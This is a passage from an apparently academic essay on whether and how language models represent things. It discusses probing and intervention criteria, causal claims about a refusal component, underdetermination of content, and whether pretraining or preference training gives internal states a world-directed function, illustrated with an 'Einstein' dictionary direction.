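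*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for deciding whether a probe has found a representation. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use them, and they must be able to misrepresent the property. To test for use, a researcher changes the activations and sees whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. This is much easier to do in a network than in a brain, but the results must be interpreted with care.

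*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims about networks, uses the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from a layer's activations, she has shown that the activations contain information about refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, she has shown that they affect refusal under the conditions she tested. But this does not show that she has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect would hold for new attempts to trick the model. If she finds a change that would have made the model refuse one request, the finding may not extend to others.

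### One result, several explanations

Suppose that removing a component makes a model refuse less often. The component might detect harmful requests, turn a detection made elsewhere into a refusal, or only send a signal that later layers need in order to work normally. Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a component is causally relevant, as the removal does here, and showing what its causal role is.

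Research on zebra finches illustrates the difficulty. If researchers suddenly silence one brain region, the bird's song is disrupted at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing also affects other circuits, so its effect isn't a reliable guide to what the region itself does. Networks can produce the opposite error. When researchers remove one component, later ones partly compensate, so a component that normally does a lot may seem to do little.

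We can resolve this by working out what else each explanation predicts. If the component detects harm, changing it should also change the model's answer when someone asks whether a request is harmful. If it only turns detections into refusals, that answer should stay the same.

Even so, Hu and colleagues note that the researcher's choices of how to alter the input and how to measure the effect can change the result of swapping activations between inputs.

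Joshi and colleagues say that any set of tests leaves an *equivalence class*, a group of hypotheses that the tests can't distinguish. For example, looking at two iron filings or weighing them won't reveal that one is magnetised, but holding a magnet near them will. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, a researcher can't separate the network's signals for the two until she finds texts in which only one changes. Joshi and colleagues cite Quine and Davidson, and compare the researcher to someone interpreting a speaker for the first time, who can't tell whether "cold" refers to temperature or discomfort.

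The comparison with Quine fits only partly. An equivalence class of hypotheses shrinks as researchers find new tests, so its members are at first only underdetermined. Content would be indeterminate only if two hypotheses still fitted after researchers had tested every possible change to every activation. Those hypotheses would agree about everything that happens inside the network, but they could still disagree about how its states relate to the world. "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and "'Warsaw' is the likely next word" might both describe the same internal state. A realist would look to the network's training to choose between them.

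### Whether training can supply a function

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) asks whether training can give language models task functions in Shea's sense.

Many language models, however, have contact only with text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages well enough to take over one side of the conversation. They thought it would not know what "coconut" means, because it has no way to connect the word with coconuts. Williams accepts that this is a serious challenge but thinks it is an open empirical question whether such models represent things in the world.

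He splits the question in two and first asks whether later processing is sensitive to the relevant internal structure. Merullo and colleagues found some evidence that it is. When a language model answered that the capital of Poland was Warsaw, certain layers added a particular list of numbers to its activations. Adding the same list while the model was processing other countries tended to push it from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

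The second question is whether the model succeeds because this structure matches something in the world. The answer depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people don't hear about it for a short while and keep writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

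To decide between the two, Williams looks at how language models are trained. Most first learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large collection of text. This training adjusts the model to match the text, whether or not the text is true, so it stabilises probable continuations. Many models then go through a second stage, in which people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. People judge the answers partly by their meaning, so this stage could also stabilise true answers.

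However, an objective that a developer wrote down does not by itself give an internal state a function. A developer may want true answers but reward popular ones. In the second stage, true answers are usually also the ones that people prefer and that the separate network scores highly, much as the frog's food is usually also a fly and a small dark moving thing. But a realist can ask how the people made their judgements. The truth of the answers made much more difference to what the training stabilised if people looked up each answer than if they chose whatever sounded plausible. How much difference it made is a fact about the training and doesn't depend on why anyone later studies the model.

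*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different doubt about theories based on selection. These theories explain why a state has the content it has, but they assume a system that already puts its states to organised use, and they don't explain how that use began. So a network's training history alone won't explain how random weights came to represent anything. The argument for indeterminacy concerns whether the network's states have determinate contents once the network is using them.

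On Shea's theory, even full access to a network's activations may not be enough to determine what the network represents, for the same reason that recordings from a brain are not enough. If two networks happened to have identical weights, but developers had trained one only to predict text and the other to give answers that people had checked, a researcher would need the training records to tell their contents apart.

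### Reading the "Einstein" direction

Suppose the direction labelled "Einstein" is active in texts about Einstein and sometimes in texts about Planck, and that it makes the network more likely to predict words such as "relativity". Egan, Dennett and a realist could agree on all of these facts.

Egan could put all these facts in her theory proper, as long as later layers respond to the direction as a unit. She would treat the label as a gloss. A theorist studying why the model makes false statements about people might say the direction represents Einstein the man, while one studying word prediction might say it represents the name. *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations* (2026) also separates a network's formal interpretation from its content, and holds that assigning properties and referents to the network's states neither creates content nor explains why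 an assignment is correct. But it leaves that explanation to a theory of representation, while Egan thinks the theorist's purposes are part of the explanation.

Dennett's test is easier to apply here than to most brains, because an autoencoder's training already balances accuracy against simplicity. In Leask and colleagues' experiment, the smallest GPT-2 dictionary used about 35 of its 768 directions at a time and had an average squared error of 2.72. The largest used about 44 of its 98,304 and had an error of 1.14. If all combinations are equally likely, listing the active directions takes about 200 bits for the smallest dictionary and about 550 for the largest. The two dictionaries are like Jones's simple pattern and Brown's more complicated one, and Dennett could call both real.

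His test doesn't always favour the same dictionary as the autoencoder's penalty. If nine coloured shapes are equally common, naming one of the nine combinations takes about 3.2 bits, and so does naming one of three colours and one of three shapes. The penalty favours nine directions, one per combination, because only one is active at a time instead of two. Compression slightly favours six, one for each colour and each shape, because there are fewer directions to define.

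A realist would ask whether the network uses the parts of the "Einstein" direction separately. Suppose a researcher changes only the part for Germany, and the model then outputs a different country of birth but still outputs "physicist" as Einstein's profession. That part would be a separate vehicle. The whole direction could be a vehicle too, if other layers respond to it as a unit.

Egan, Dennett and the realist disagree most clearly about whether the direction's activity is a mistake when the text is about Planck. For Egan, the answer depends on the gloss. Dennett might say there is no answer if "Einstein" and "German physicist" fit the record equally well. A realist could measure whether the activity helps the network predict texts about Planck. If it usually makes the predictions worse, by making "relativity" more likely where the text has "quantum", that is evidence that the activity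 is a mistake and that the content is nearer to "Einstein". If it usually makes them better, "German physicist" is the better candidate. The test needs many texts because even an accurate state can lead to a wrong prediction when a writer says something unexpected.
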